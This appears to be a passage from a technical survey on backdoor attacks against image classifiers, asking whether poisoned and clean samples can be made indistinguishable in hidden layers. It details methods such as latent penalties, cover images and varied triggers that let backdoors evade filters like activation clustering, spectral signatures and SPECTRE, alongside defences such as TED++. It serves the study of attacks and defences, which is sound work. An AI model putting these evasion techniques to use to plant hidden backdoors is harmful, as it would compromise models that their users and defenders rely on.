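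The supplement also reports the normalised Wasserstein distance that remained between poisoned and clean samples with the same predicted class. On CIFAR-10 it was 0.084, compared with 0.027 between random subsets of the clean data and 0.253 for WaNet, an attack that warps images slightly and has no latent penalty. On MNIST the corresponding values were 0.045, 0.010 and 0.351. The Wasserstein Backdoor thus removed most of the gap, but its poisoned samples were still three to four and a half times as far from the clean ones as random clean subsets were from each other.

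### Differences that the Wasserstein penalty misses

For CIFAR-10, the penalty measures representations along only ten directions in a 512-dimensional latent space, so at least 502 independent directions are perpendicular to all ten. If a trigger adds a vector perpendicular to all ten to every clean airplane's representation, the ten projections stay the same and the penalty is zero. The vector can be any length, so the shifted representations could be completely separate from the clean ones.

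Doan and colleagues nevertheless state as a theorem that their distance is a valid distance between distributions, which requires it to be zero only when the distributions are identical. They prove the triangle inequality correctly. To show that zero distance implies identical distributions, they write that "it can be shown" that the projections are injective, meaning that different representations never have the same projection. They conclude that matching projections imply matching distributions. They do not prove injectivity, and the shifted airplanes are a counterexample.

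The theorem would still fail with enough directions to span the latent space. For example, in a two-dimensional latent space with both axes as directions, one group could have points at (0, 0) and (1, 1) and the other at (0, 1) and (1, 0). On either axis, each group has one point at 0 and one at 1, so the distance is zero although the groups share no points. Two groups can match perfectly along a finite set of directions and still differ in how their coordinates combine.

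A weaker version of the theorem is true. If all distinct points in the combined samples have different projections on some line, then the samples are identical whenever their projections on that line match exactly. Real samples may well satisfy this condition. But training only makes the penalty small, and even with a very small penalty, the samples can still differ greatly in the 502 directions that the penalty ignores.

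The experimental results hold despite the flaw in the proof, because the clustering test used the whole representation. Doan and colleagues also compared 5,000 clean images with 500 triggered ones along the direction of greatest variance, as in spectral signatures, and found no clear separation. One of these tests would probably have revealed a large gap outside the ten directions, but both might have missed a small gap in a direction where clean images barely vary. Neither Doan and colleagues nor Tan and Shokri tried SPECTRE, which is better at finding such gaps. The supplement reports a remaining distance of 0.084 but doesn't specify the directions used to measure it. If they were the same ten, that figure, like the penalty, would miss any gap outside them.

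### Which clean images should triggered images resemble?

To get past the filters, an attacker needs triggered images to resemble clean images of the target class. The published formulas for both attacks instead compare triggered images with clean images of every class. Eliminating that difference entirely would give both sets of images the same distribution and destroy the backdoor. In a task with ten equal classes, about 10% of clean images land in the target class's region, so only about 10% of triggered images would land there too. With an ASR of 99%, the total variation distance between triggered images and all clean images must be at least 0.89.

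The classification loss stops training from going that far. Triggered images have to stay in the target region, where the only clean images they can resemble are those the network also assigns to the target class. This probably explains why the attacks work despite the mismatch in the formulas.

The mismatch is worse in Zhao, Chen and colleagues' *DEFEAT* (2022). The attack attaches small classifiers to several late layers and penalises differences between these classifiers' outputs for the same image with and without the trigger. This pulls a triggered truck towards clean trucks, which works against the source-side gap that a backdoor needs. The attack still succeeded on 98.8% to nearly 100% of triggered images across three datasets and three network designs, so the penalty can't have closed that gap in the penultimate layer. Zhao and colleagues did not run a clustering test, and their results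 provide little evidence about separation from the target class.

*When the World Lies* (2026) tests an attack on a world model, a network that predicts the effects of actions, in a simulated control task. When the trigger was very faint, the encoder's representations of triggered and clean observations were indistinguishable. The attacker still controlled 95% of the steps when the trigger was present, but the system no longer performed reliably without the trigger.

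Zhong, Qian and Zhang (2022), in *Imperceptible Backdoor Attack*, penalized the squared distance between a triggered image's representation and the average representation of clean target-class images, which are the right comparison group. The trigger changes a small share of pixels by a single brightness step. The attack succeeded on 99.87% of images in GTSRB and 99.96% in CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces.

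Zhong and colleagues' evidence of blending comes from pruning. Without the penalty, pruning 504 neurons lowered the ASR to 23.5% and clean accuracy by about 3%. With the penalty, pruning could not remove the backdoor without damaging clean accuracy. This suggests that triggered and clean images rely on many of the same neurons, but Zhong and colleagues did not test whether a filter could separate the two groups of images. The penalty is smallest when every triggered image sits exactly at the clean average, but the triggered images would then be detectable because they would have no spread, unlike the clean ones.

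In *Backdoor Attack with Mode Mixture Latent Modification*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2024) retrained only the final layer of a clean network, leaving the feature extractor unchanged. For CIFAR-10, that layer holds about 5,000 of the network's 11 million parameters. Before retraining, they constructed points in the latent space a quarter of the way from other classes to the target class and labelled them as the target class. Retraining then expanded the target region into the gaps between classes. To attack, they added noise to an image until its representation was close to a point about halfway between the target class and another class, which now fell inside the expanded region.

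The attack success rate was 100% on CIFAR-10 and 94% on TinyImageNet. The Rand indices were 0.48 and 0.40, compared with 0.74 and 1.00 for a patch attack in the same tests. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that adversarial embedding and the Wasserstein Backdoor may blend better. Their own design causes some separation because it places triggered images between classes rather than among typical target-class images. They also tried to move images all the way into the target class, but on CIFAR-10 this required noise with an average size of 2.90, compared with 1.28 for the halfway points, which made the trigger easier to notice.

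### How much separation remains?

More recent work gives a reason to check claims of blending against measurements. *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents an attack called Grond, which adds a faint adversarial pattern to correctly labelled images of the target class and limits the weights of unusually sensitive channels during training. Grond is designed to avoid leaving traces in the weights. The researchers found such traces in many earlier attacks, including ones designed to blend in the latent space. They describe Grond's inseparable representations as a by-product.

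In *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints*, Tajalli, Berendsen and colleagues (2026) measured Grond and nine other attacks. With 5% of the CIFAR-10 training images poisoned, Grond had an ASR of 92.9% and a silhouette score of 0.435, against 0.507 for an ordinary patch, so it reduced the separation somewhat but did not come close to removing it. On Imagenette, a set of larger photographs, the score fell to 0.031, but the ASR also fell, to 60.2%. Tajalli and colleagues, who include Grond's first author, warn that low separation may mean only that the attacker failed to implant the backdoor properly. They computed the scores after reducing the representations to two dimensions, so the values are not comparable with those of Qi and colleagues.

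The Wasserstein Backdoor's ASR is too high for complete blending, which would have made the ASR equal to the recall for the target class. On CIFAR-10, the ASR was 99% and accuracy on clean images was 94%. If recall for the target class was also about 94%, the total variation distance on test images was at least 0.05. On TinyImageNet, where clean accuracy was 57%, the same calculation gives a distance of at least 0.42.

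A filter may not be able to use the difference that the second figure measures, even if it sounds large, because much of it could come from clean target-class images that the network misclassifies. Doan and colleagues removed this part of the difference by comparing images with the same predicted class. It would also usually be smaller on training images, which a network recognises more reliably than new ones. The bound rules out identical distributions on test images, but it doesn't show that the attack leaves a cluster for a filter to find.

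These results still refute a strong and practically important form of the necessity claim. A standard network can have a backdoor that works about 99% of the time without the distinct cluster that activation clustering and spectral signatures rely on. The attacker doesn't need the artificial extra layers from the earlier construction. The results don't rule out the weaker claim that a good enough test would always find some difference in the penultimate layer of a realistically trained network, because none of these experiments used the best possible test.

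Further training with the discriminator lowered the Rand index of Tan and Shokri's VGG network on CIFAR-10 from 0.998 to 0.0006, while the trigger, the images and the architecture stayed the same. The separation in the original network was therefore a result of how they trained it. A poison-only attacker could not remove the separation this way, because a victim who trained on those poisoned images in the usual way would get the network with a Rand index of 0.998.

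## Does the separation disappear, or move to earlier layers?

Adversarial embedding and the Wasserstein Backdoor make triggered inputs' activations resemble those of clean inputs at a single hidden layer, the one defenders usually inspect. Neither attack penalises differences in earlier layers. A defender who has the trained model and examines those layers might still find the triggered inputs clustered apart from the clean ones.

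In *Enhancing Backdoor Attacks with Multi-Level MMD Regularization*, Xia, Niu and colleagues (2021) measured the separation at three depths, then trained networks to remove it at either the last depth or all three.

### The gap at three depths

Xia and colleagues trained backdoors into four standard image classifiers on CIFAR-10 and CelebA. They sorted the CelebA faces into eight classes by whether they had makeup, an open mouth and a smile. They used four triggers: a patch, a faint overlay, a wave pattern and a slight warping of the image. They added one poisoned sample for every ten clean ones.

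Counting every convolution, normalisation, activation and pooling step as a layer, they took representations from the 14th, 21st and 28th of 30 layers in VGG-11, and from the 27th, 39th and 51st of 53 in ResNet-18. The earliest layer they measured in each network is about halfway through.

Their main measure was the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which compares two groups through the similarity of their members. A kernel function *k* scores how similar two representations are. The Gaussian kernel, a common choice, gives 1 for identical points and falls towards 0 as they move apart. For two groups *X* and *Y*,

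MMD² = mean *k*(*x*, *x*′) + mean *k*(*y*, *y*′) − 2 · mean *k*(*x*, *y*).

The first mean is over pairs within *X*, the second is over pairs within *Y*, and the third is over pairs with one member from each group. If members of different groups are as similar as members of the same group, MMD² is zero. If all of *X* sits at one point and all of *Y* at another, and the similarity between the two points is 0.6, MMD² is 1 + 1 − 1.2 = 0.8. If that similarity is 0, MMD² is 2. Xia and colleagues combined Gaussian kernels of several widths, so their values can exceed 2.

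With a Gaussian kernel, the MMD between two distributions is zero only if they are identical, whereas the Wasserstein Backdoor's penalty can be zero even when they differ.

To interpret the distances, Xia and colleagues computed two baselines: the distance between random sets of clean target-class images, and the distance from the target class to the nearest other class. These are the MMD² values for a patch trigger in VGG-11 on CIFAR-10:

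| Compared with clean target-class images | 14th layer | 21st layer | 28th layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triggered inputs | 0.41 | 0.84 | 2.88 |
| Nearest other class | 0.18 | 0.44 | 2.47 |
| More clean target-class images | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.01 |

At the 14th layer, inputs with a patch trigger were more than twice as far from the clean target class as the nearest genuine class was. Warping is much harder to see than a patch, but it produced an even wider gap in the same layer, with triggered inputs at a distance of 0.77 and the nearest class at 0.22. The distances grow with depth because later layers spread the classes out. This spreading increases MMD, even though the best possible test can't distinguish triggered inputs from clean ones any better in a later layer than in an earlier one.

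Xia and colleagues repeated the comparison with two other distance measures. For each measure, they ranked the triggered inputs' distance against the two baselines, from 1 for the smallest to 3 for the largest, and then averaged the three ranks. About 70% of the averages were exactly 3, so in those cases the triggered inputs were farther away than the nearest class on every measure. Ordinary training had left a large gap at all three depths.

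### Penalising one layer or three

To close the gap, Xia and colleagues added a term to the usual loss on clean and poisoned samples:

*L*(clean) + *L*(poisoned) + λ · (average MMD² over the chosen layers).

The MMD compares poisoned samples only with clean images of the target class. The weight λ was 0.3 in the main tests. Training used batches of 256 images, so on CIFAR-10 a typical update compared about 23 poisoned samples with about 23 clean ones.

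Xia and colleagues tested the networks with activation clustering, spectral signatures and subspace reconstruction. In subspace reconstruction, a defender takes about 200 clean images and finds the directions that account for 90% of the energy in their representations, and then flags any input whose representation loses a lot of its energy when projected onto those directions. They scored each method by F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged inputs that carry the trigger) and recall (the share of triggered inputs that the method flags).

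Penalising only the last of the three layers left the backdoor detectable at the earlier two. At the earliest layer, about halfway through the network, activation clustering scored 0.962 on CIFAR-10, spectral signatures 0.985 and subspace reconstruction 0.867. A defender could therefore defeat the attack by running an existing filter on an earlier layer.

Penalising all three layers worked much better for the attacker. Activation clustering had scored between 0.979 and 0.997 on ordinary backdoored networks, but its scores fell to 0.598, 0.546 and 0.645 at the three depths. The tests contained equal numbers of clean and triggered inputs, so a detector that flagged everything would have scored 0.67. The other two methods deteriorated similarly. Average ASR fell only from 0.993 to 0.992, and accuracy on clean images from 0.907 to 0.902.

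So when the attacker applied the penalty only to the last layer, the separation remained in the earlier ones. Xia and colleagues also report that this single-layer penalty increased the difference at the earliest layer, but the evidence for this is slight. The average rank on CIFAR-10 rose from 2.792 to 2.833, which is a net change of two places across 48 rankings (16 networks and three distance measures).

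The same rankings suggest that the three-layer penalty did not remove the separation completely. The averages fell to 1.979, 1.979 and 2.0, which Xia and colleagues describe as basically the lowest possible. But a rank of 2 means that triggered inputs were still farther from clean target-class images than those images were from one another. If the groups had blended completely, the triggered inputs would have ranked first about half the time by chance, and the average would have been near 1.5. Sampling could explain part of this result. CIFAR-10 has only 1,000 test images per class, and if the random sets of 500 clean images overlapped, the measured distance between them was too low.

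A linear kernel weakened all three filters, but Gaussian kernels weakened them more. With a linear kernel, MMD is just the distance between the two groups' averages, so it doesn't measure differences in spread.

The penalty also did little against Neural Cleanse, a defence that searches for the smallest patch that makes the network assign images to a given class, rather than looking for two clusters. An unusually small patch suggests a backdoor. Neural Cleanse could still reconstruct patch triggers from the penalised networks on CIFAR-10, though it was less reliable on CelebA.

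### The best layer depends on the attack

Separation can be missing from the last layer even when training does not penalise it. *FLARE* (Hou, Luo and colleagues, 2024) examined attacks in which the trigger shifts every class to the next one, so that the model labels a triggered airplane as a car and a triggered car as a bird. Ordinary training on patched images with these labels produced a backdoor that worked 83% of the time. In plots of the representations, the poisoned samples stood apart in shallow and middle layers, but less so in deep ones. With a warping trigger, they were hard to distinguish in most layers.

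Activation clustering on the last hidden layer detected 0.04% of the poisoned samples in the patch attack and none in the warping attack. Hou and colleagues built a filter that takes the most abnormal activation from every channel in every hidden layer and clusters the combined list, leaving out the last few layers if they separate the clean classes. It detected 100% of the poisoned samples in the patch attack and 95.76% in the warping attack, with almost no false alarms.

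A plausible reason for the difference is that a trigger that shifts every class can't make the network ignore the image's content. The network has to recognise an airplane before it can label the image a car, so the content still matters in the final layers. A defender who checks only the last layer may miss separation that is easy to find in earlier layers.

### Following an input's path

Another approach compares how inputs change from layer to layer. In *Robust Backdoor Detection for Deep Learning via Topological Evolution Dynamics*, Mo, Zhang and colleagues (2023) reason that triggered trucks and clean airplanes must take different paths through the network, because they look different at the input but get the same label at the output. Their method, TED, tests for that difference in four steps.

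1. The defender collects a small set of clean images from every class and records their representations at each layer.
2. When a new input arrives, the defender notes the class that the network predicts for it.
3. At each layer, the defender sorts the clean images by their distance from the new input, and records the rank of the nearest one that belongs to the predicted class.
4. The defender compares the resulting list of ranks with the lists for clean images, using principal component analysis to flag unusual ones.

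For example, a clean airplane might have ranks of 4, 2, 1, 1 and 1 over five layers, because other airplanes are near it in every layer. A triggered truck that the network calls an airplane might have ranks of 30, 45, 20, 2 and 1, because its neighbours are trucks in the early layers and airplanes appear among them only in the last two. Mo and colleagues use ranks because raw distances are not comparable across layers of different sizes.

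"Robust Backdoor Detection for Deep Learning via Topological Evolution Dynamics" tests its detector, TED, on a new attack that generates a different trigger for each image and works on only one source class. On CIFAR-10, the attack succeeded 98.4% of the time. SCAn caught 36.5% of the triggered inputs. TED caught all of them but also flagged 5.5% of ordinary clean images.

Mo and colleagues then tried to evade TED by adding three different penalties to the training loss. One pulled triggered inputs towards the centre of the target class, and another matched them to clean target-class images in the first few layers only. With each penalty, the ASR stayed above 99% and TED still detected every triggered input. Its AUC, the probability that a detector gives a random triggered input a higher score than a random clean one, was 0.99. When they matched the first few layers, the difference appeared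 in the middle layers. These experiments used only handwritten digits and one penalty weight, so they are weak evidence of what a more determined attacker could achieve.

Relabelling clean images so that triggered inputs would have neighbours with the right label did defeat TED. When half the images of a class had wrong labels, TED's detection rate dropped to 50%, but the network's accuracy on that class also dropped to 50%.

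Attackers can also poison the data in ways that distort the rank lists, a more serious weakness that *TED-LaST* (2025) addresses. It gives each class its own detector, adds up the distances over the layers, and weights some layers more than others. It detects Adap-Blend and Adap-Patch, two attacks by Qi and colleagues that suppress latent separation through poisoned data alone. It also detects a strengthened attack designed for the test, which combines correctly labelled triggered images with two other ways of disguising the poison.

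*TED++* (Le, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) traces TED's failures to its use of ranks alone. When the defender has few clean images, a triggered truck's closest neighbour can be an airplane that is still very far away. TED++ therefore estimates how far clean images of each class spread at each layer, and gives the worst possible rank to any input outside that range. The table lists AUCs for the two attacks by Qi and colleagues on CIFAR-10, where both succeeded about 87% of the time.

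| Attack | Clean images per class | TED | TED++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adap-Blend | 20 | 0.760 | 0.998 |
| Adap-Blend | 5 | 0.623 | 0.931 |
| Adap-Patch | 20 | 0.836 | 0.993 |
| Adap-Patch | 5 | 0.864 | 0.996 |

Le and colleagues also plotted one attack layer by layer. Triggered and clean inputs were close together in the early layers, separated in the middle layers and close together again near the end. Jebreel and colleagues found a similar pattern in the angles they measured.

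Le and colleagues conclude from results like these that perfect inseparability "has proven infeasible" so far, and that a poisoned input's path is inherently different. The second claim is stronger than their evidence, because none of the nine attacks they tested penalises latent differences at several layers, as Xia and colleagues did. TED++ may well detect the backdoors in Xia and colleagues' networks, but Le and colleagues did not test it on them.

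TED also performs poorly in most settings against a backdoor planted without poisoned training, according to *Rounding-Guided Backdoor Injection in Deep Learning Model Quantization* (2025). Developers can compress a network by rounding its weights to lower precision, and the attack chooses how to round each weight so that a backdoor appears. The rounding changes the clean network only slightly, which may leave less for a detector to find. TED's poor results don't show that clean and triggered inputs follow identical paths through the network.

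### What the first layers must still encode

None of these experiments removed the separation at every layer. Xia and colleagues came closest, but they penalised it at only three layers, all in the second half of the network. For a small patch trigger in a convolutional network, simple geometry suggests that no attacker could remove the separation from the first few layers.

Suppose the trigger is a 4 × 4 pixel white square in the corner of a 32 × 32 image, and each first-layer unit takes input from a 3 × 3 window. The square can then affect only 25 of the layer's 1,024 positions. At the other 999, a truck image produces the same values with or without the square. The network has to recognise clean trucks from this layer's output, and the corner contributes little to that. So any method that separates clean trucks from clean airplanes using those 999 positions also separates triggered trucks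 from clean airplanes.

The affected region grows slowly with depth. By the 14th layer of VGG-11, two pooling steps have reduced the grid to 8 × 8, and the square can affect 16 of its 64 positions. The other 48 are the same with or without the trigger, and each depends on a large part of the image. If the square is this small, even the three-layer penalty can't have made triggered and clean inputs indistinguishable at this depth unless those 48 positions had stopped carrying useful information about the image. A classifier trained on them should still separate most triggered trucks from airplanes.

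Activation clustering can do badly in the same layer because clean classes are still close together there. In the ordinary network, the MMD² between the target class and the nearest other class was 0.18, while the trigger raised the distance for triggered inputs to 0.41. The penalty probably removed most of the trigger's contribution and left the difference between truck and airplane images. This would also explain why triggered inputs were closer to the target class than the nearest other class was, but farther from it than other clean airplanes.

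A warp or an overlay changes the whole image, so the count of untouched positions doesn't apply. Even so, a layer that processes nine pixels at a time is unlikely to make a slightly warped truck resemble an airplane.

The early layers also have to preserve the difference between triggered and clean trucks, so they carry information about both what the picture shows and whether it contains the trigger. The network can discard the difference between a triggered truck and an airplane only after it has combined these two kinds of information.

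The separation that remains in the early layers may only reflect that an image labelled airplane shows a truck. A defender with a few clean images of each class can exploit this, as TED does, but clustering only the suspect images may not reveal it. How early a realistic network can merge triggered and clean target-class samples is still unknown, because nobody has penalised separation at every layer and then tested each layer with a detector trained on known triggered inputs.

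All of these penalties require control over training. Xia and colleagues tried to do without that control. They optimised a trigger on a clean network so that it changed the prediction while keeping the representations close to those of clean images, then used the trigger to poison a dataset. A new network trained on that data in the usual way learned a solution that was easier to learn but concealed the trigger less well.

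## Can poisoned data alone remove the separation?

An attacker who can only poison the data cannot add a penalty to the loss, so they have to find training examples that lead an ordinarily trained model to represent poisoned and clean samples alike. Whether such examples exist depends on why ordinary training separates the two groups.

### Two accounts of the separation

Qi and colleagues offer two explanations for the separation. One is that the trigger signal is far stronger than the task requires, and the other is that the network learns a shortcut apart from its main task. They describe these explanations as heuristic and complementary.

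Neither account makes separation inevitable, but they suggest different ways to reduce it. If the strength of the signal causes the gap, an attacker could shrink the gap by adding training examples on which a strong signal leads to errors. If the shortcut causes the gap, a weaker signal would still set the poisoned samples apart, and the attacker would have to make a triggered image's label depend on the image's content as well as the trigger.

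An experiment by Tang and colleagues supports parts of both accounts. They put a trigger on 200 images of traffic signs from a single class, 0.5% of the training data, and relabelled them as the target class. The resulting network assigned 54.6% of triggered signs from all classes to the target class. It had learned something close to a trigger-only rule, as the shortcut account predicts. But the trigger worked almost every time on pictures that belonged to no class, so the content of genuine signs evidently weakened its effect, as the strong-signal account assumes. With 2,000 poisoned images from one class, the rate across all classes rose to 67.1%, and with 2,000 from ten classes it rose to 95.8%.

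### Optimised triggers do not survive retraining

The most direct approach is to design a trigger that makes images blend in with clean target-class samples in latent space from the start. Xia and colleagues optimised such a trigger on a clean network, but it blended in less well once a new network trained on the poisoned data. The clean network had never learned the trigger, so it represented triggered images using features it already used for ordinary pictures. A victim's network trains on the poisoned samples and can lower its loss by learning the trigger as a separate feature, which makes its representations differ from the ones the attacker optimised.

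Xia and colleagues call their failed attempt preliminary and report no measurements for it. They still expect that poisoned data alone can reduce the difference, so the failure is evidence that the task is hard, not that it is impossible.

*Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026) describes a similar difficulty. It presents a defence that steers poisoned and clean features into separate branches of a network during training, and tests it against poisoned images optimised to have features like those of clean ones. The attack worked on 80.8% of triggered inputs without the defence and on 1.9% with it. The paper's explanation is that stealth produced by a special loss transfers poorly to a model trained without that loss. However, this attack is a weak test of what poisoned data can achieve, because it did so much damage to ordinary accuracy. The undefended network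 classified only 75.6% of clean images correctly, compared with 90.0% for the defended one.

### A trigger that works for only one class

Tang and colleagues' targeted contamination attack (TaCT) makes the label depend on the image's content. The attacker might put a patch on trucks and label them as airplanes, then put the same patch on frogs and ships but keep their correct labels. The patched frogs and ships are regularization samples (Tang and colleagues call them cover images), which carry the trigger but keep their correct label. A network that responded to the patch alone would misclassify them.

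Few cover images were needed. On traffic signs, when poisoned samples made up 2% of the training data and cover images made up 0.1%, the trigger worked on 97.0% of signs from the source class and 12.1% of signs from other classes. With 1% cover images, the rates were 98.0% and 4.7%.

The TaCT attack defeated activation clustering but not SCAn. Qi and colleagues later found that TaCT still left a visible gap between poisoned and clean target-class samples when they trained the network with the usual random flips and crops. SPECTRE removed every poisoned sample whether the attack used 50, 100 or 150 of them. When Qi and colleagues gave TaCT the more varied triggers from one of their own attacks, SPECTRE still removed at least 90% of the poisoned samples.

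A plausible reason is that TaCT replaces one simple rule with another. The network can no longer learn "patch means airplane", but it can learn "truck with patch means airplane". No training example is an exception to this second rule, so the data doesn't limit how strong the signal for that combination can become.

Tang and colleagues also searched for a trigger that would get TaCT past SCAn. In each round they poisoned the data, trained a network, ran SCAn and adjusted the trigger to lower SCAn's score for the target class. After 10,000 rounds, which took a month on a machine with two graphics processors, the score had not fallen meaningfully. The trigger's size had hardly changed either, so the search method may have made no progress. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether a suitable trigger exists.

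Tang and colleagues give another reason to think that a poison-only attacker would struggle. SCAn relies on a covariance matrix that describes how representations vary within a class, and an attacker would have to estimate it from substitute networks. The team trained 100 networks that differed only in their random starting weights. The difference between two networks' matrices was typically about as large as a matrix itself.

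This probably overstates the attacker's problem. Random starting weights affect which unit represents which feature, so two networks can have very different matrices even if poisoned and clean samples are arranged the same way in both. An attacker who wants the groups to mix doesn't need to know which coordinates they will mix at.

### Triggered images with correct labels

Qi and colleagues designed two attacks, Adap-Blend and Adap-Patch, to counter both supposed causes of separation. Like TaCT, the attacks use regularization samples, but they draw them at random from all classes. Some truck images with the trigger are labeled "airplane" and others "truck", and no simple rule determines which.

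Suppose, for example, that a clean truck's truck score exceeds its airplane score by 10, and the trigger shifts the difference by 20 in favour of airplane. A triggered truck labelled "airplane" then has almost no loss, but one labelled "truck" has a loss of about 10. Training on both therefore weakens the shift. If equal numbers of triggered trucks carry each label and the network can't distinguish the two kinds, the loss is lowest with a shift of 10, which gives both labels the same probability. To reduce the loss further, the network has to combine the trigger with details of individual images. Qi and colleagues expect the resulting representations to be a more balanced mixture of trigger and content.

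With a shift of 10, the attack would succeed only about half the time. Qi and colleagues therefore put weakened triggers in the training data and use a stronger one at test time. If the stronger trigger shifts the scores twice as far, a truck image with the trigger gets an airplane score 10 above its truck score, and the attack succeeds.

They also vary the trigger from one training image to the next, so that the poisoned samples have less in common and are less likely to form a compact cluster. Adap-Blend overlays a faint picture on the image. In training, each sample gets only a random half of the picture's pieces, fainter than at test time. Adap-Patch gives each training sample one of four semi-transparent patches, then uses two opaque ones together at test time. Adap-Blend uses one regularization sample per poisoned sample, and Adap-Patch uses two.

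The main experiment used CIFAR-10 and ResNet-20, a small network, with 150 poisoned samples. The table gives averages over three runs and compares the two attacks with the six earlier attacks that Qi and colleagues tested against the same filters.

| Measure | Six earlier attacks | Adap-Blend | Adap-Patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASR without defence | 89.0–99.9% | 76.5% | 97.5% |
| Silhouette score | 0.26–0.47 | 0.107 | 0.086 |
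| Elimination by spectral signatures | 53.8–98.0% | 13.3% | 10.0% |
| Elimination by activation clustering | 0–100% | 0% | 0% |
| Elimination by SCAn | 0–100% | 0% | 0% |
| Elimination by SPECTRE | 96.4–100% | 6.9% | 0% |
| ASR after SPECTRE and retraining | 0.8–7.7% | 69.0% | 94.8% |

Random flips and crops can change how well a filter works, so Qi and colleagues trained each network with and without them and reported the filter's better result. This made the comparison fair to the defenders. The backdoored networks' accuracy on clean images stayed at about 91.5%, close to that of a network without a backdoor.

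Two further tests indicate that the regularization samples matter as well as the choice of trigger. When Qi and colleagues used Adap-Patch's four patches without regularization samples, SPECTRE removed 94.7% of the poisoned samples. When they added regularization samples to an existing attack that uses scattered pixels as triggers, the share SPECTRE removed fell from 64% to 10%.

### Why SPECTRE found nothing

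SPECTRE's elimination rate of 0% against Adap-Patch over three runs is most likely the result of filtering the wrong class, rather than a failure to separate poisoned airplanes from clean ones. SPECTRE removes images only from the class it scores as most suspicious. In this experiment it removed 225 images, 1.5 times the number of poisoned samples. If it had removed 225 images at random from the 5,150 or so labelled "airplane", it would have eliminated about 4.4% of the poisoned samples, or six or seven per run.

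Adap-Patch hid which class was poisoned, but SPECTRE might still have separated the poisoned samples from the clean ones in the airplane class if it had been told to check that class. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SCR*, ran a similar test with Adap-Blend. They gave SPECTRE the target class and the number of poisoned samples, and it found 83.4% of them on CIFAR-10, with 0.17% false alarms. They also used a larger network and 500 poisoned samples, so the extra information may not explain the whole improvement.

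Spectral signatures filters every class, so its results are easier to interpret. It found 13.3% of Adap-Blend's poisoned samples, three times the chance rate, and 10.0% of Adap-Patch's, more than twice the chance rate. So the poisoned samples were still somewhat more extreme than the clean ones, but not enough to make the filter useful.

### Limits of the two attacks

Both attacks depend on keeping the number of poisoned samples small. Qi and colleagues varied the number from 50 to 1,000 and increased the regularization samples in proportion. At 1,000, which is 2% of the training set and about a sixth of the images labelled "airplane", the filters worked much better. They attribute this to the trigger becoming so common in the data that the network learns a strong signal for it despite the regularization. They conclude that the attacks need a moderate poison rate to stay hidden.

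The victim's choice of network also matters. In MobileNet-V2, the spectral signatures defense detected only about 3% of the poisoned samples. In VGG-16, it detected 59.3% for Adap-Blend and 53.3% for Adap-Patch, about the same share as for an ordinary overlay attack in ResNet-20. This partly supports the early warning by Chen and colleagues about unknown architectures.

Results on other datasets were also mixed. On Imagenette, SPECTRE found none of the poisoned samples from Adap-Blend or Adap-Patch, but it found all of those from the ordinary overlay and patch attacks. On the GTSRB traffic signs, it found none of the samples from Adap-Blend or the ordinary overlay attack, so its failure on Adap-Blend isn't evidence that those samples blend in with clean ones. Spectral signatures found 74.4% of Adap-Patch's samples on GTSRB, but also discarded a quarter of the clean images.

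These figures are for training samples. The trigger is stronger at test time and may push inputs farther from the clean airplanes, which could help explain why TED++ detected both attacks so well.

Qi and colleagues acknowledge that they could still see a difference between poisoned and clean samples when they fit a boundary using knowledge of which samples were poisoned. They leave open whether poisoned data alone could make the two groups completely indistinguishable. Their experiments refute the narrower claim that ordinary training on poisoned data always leaves a cluster these four filters can find.

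### Poisoning images near the decision boundary

An attacker can also choose which images to poison. Most attacks pick them at random, which mostly yields typical members of their class. In *Stealthy Backdoor Attack via Confidence-driven Sampling*, He, Xing and colleagues (2023) found that typical images are a poor choice for staying hidden, because the closer an image was to the centre of its own class in a clean network, the farther it tended to be from the centre of the target class after poisoning.

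The attacker trains a substitute network on clean data and uses it to choose images. An image qualifies if the probabilities the network gives to its true class and to the target class differ by no more than a threshold. With a threshold of 0.2 and airplane as the target class, a truck image that gets 45% for truck and 40% for airplane would qualify, but one that gets 95% and 1% would not. The method works with any trigger, including those of Adap-Blend and Adap-Patch.

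He and colleagues support the idea with a simple model in which two classes fill two discs of radius *r* in a two-dimensional latent space. They measure how much a poisoned point *x* stands out by its squared Mahalanobis distance from the target class, which expresses distance relative to the spread of the class. With many clean samples and the target class centred at zero, this approaches

4‖*x*‖² / *r*².

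The value is 4 at the edge of the target disc and 16 at twice the radius, so a point closer to the target class is less of an outlier. However, the model also predicts a lower ASR for points far from the centre of their own class.

Under the formula, clean points in the target disc score at most 4, so any poisoned point outside the disc, however close, scores higher than every clean one. In this model, choosing images near the boundary makes poisoned samples less extreme, but it hides them only if the trigger moves them into the disc. The model assumes a fixed latent space, whereas a real network can learn new features for the trigger.

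In the main experiments on CIFAR-10, He and colleagues poisoned 0.2% of the images, trained a ResNet-18, filtered the data with spectral signatures, and retrained the network. After retraining, a patch attack worked 0.5% of the time if the poisoned images had been chosen at random and 20.2% of the time if they were ambiguous. For an overlay attack, using ambiguous images raised the success rate from 43.7% to 55.7%. When the attacker could choose from only 1% of the training images, it raised the patch attack's success rate from 0.6% to 8.5%. The filter still removed most of the patch attack's effect, so the ambiguous images had not blended in completely.

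For Adap-Blend, He and colleagues also report a gain, from 62% to 70.1% after the same filter, but the comparison is doubtful. The 62% and seven other baseline figures for Adap-Blend and Adap-Patch match numbers in Qi and colleagues' tables to the decimal, even though Qi and colleagues used a smaller network and 150 poisoned samples instead of 100. He and colleagues list two of the eight figures as attack success rates, but they are elimination rates in Qi and colleagues' tables. The results for the ordinary patch and overlay are better evidence that the choice of images matters.

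### Fewer poisoned samples and better filters

Some recent attacks make poisoned samples harder to find by using far fewer of them. *The Eminence in Shadow* (Feng, Pu and colleagues, 2025) presents Eminence, an attack that poisons 0.01% of the training data, or five images in CIFAR-10. The attacker optimises a faint trigger on a substitute network so that triggered images from all classes have similar representations. Because the images come from every class, Feng and colleagues expect the group to settle in a sparsely populated region between classes, where a few relabelled samples can move the decision boundary. The attack success rate was above 99% for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 when the attacker changed the labels, and above 90% in nearly all other settings.

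Eminence draws triggered inputs into a compact group, the kind of structure clustering is designed to find, and isn't designed to blend them with the target class. Feng and colleagues tested three detectors that examine individual inputs, and two of the detectors missed most of the triggered inputs. Their main results include no measure of separation from clean target-class samples and no test with the four filters discussed here.

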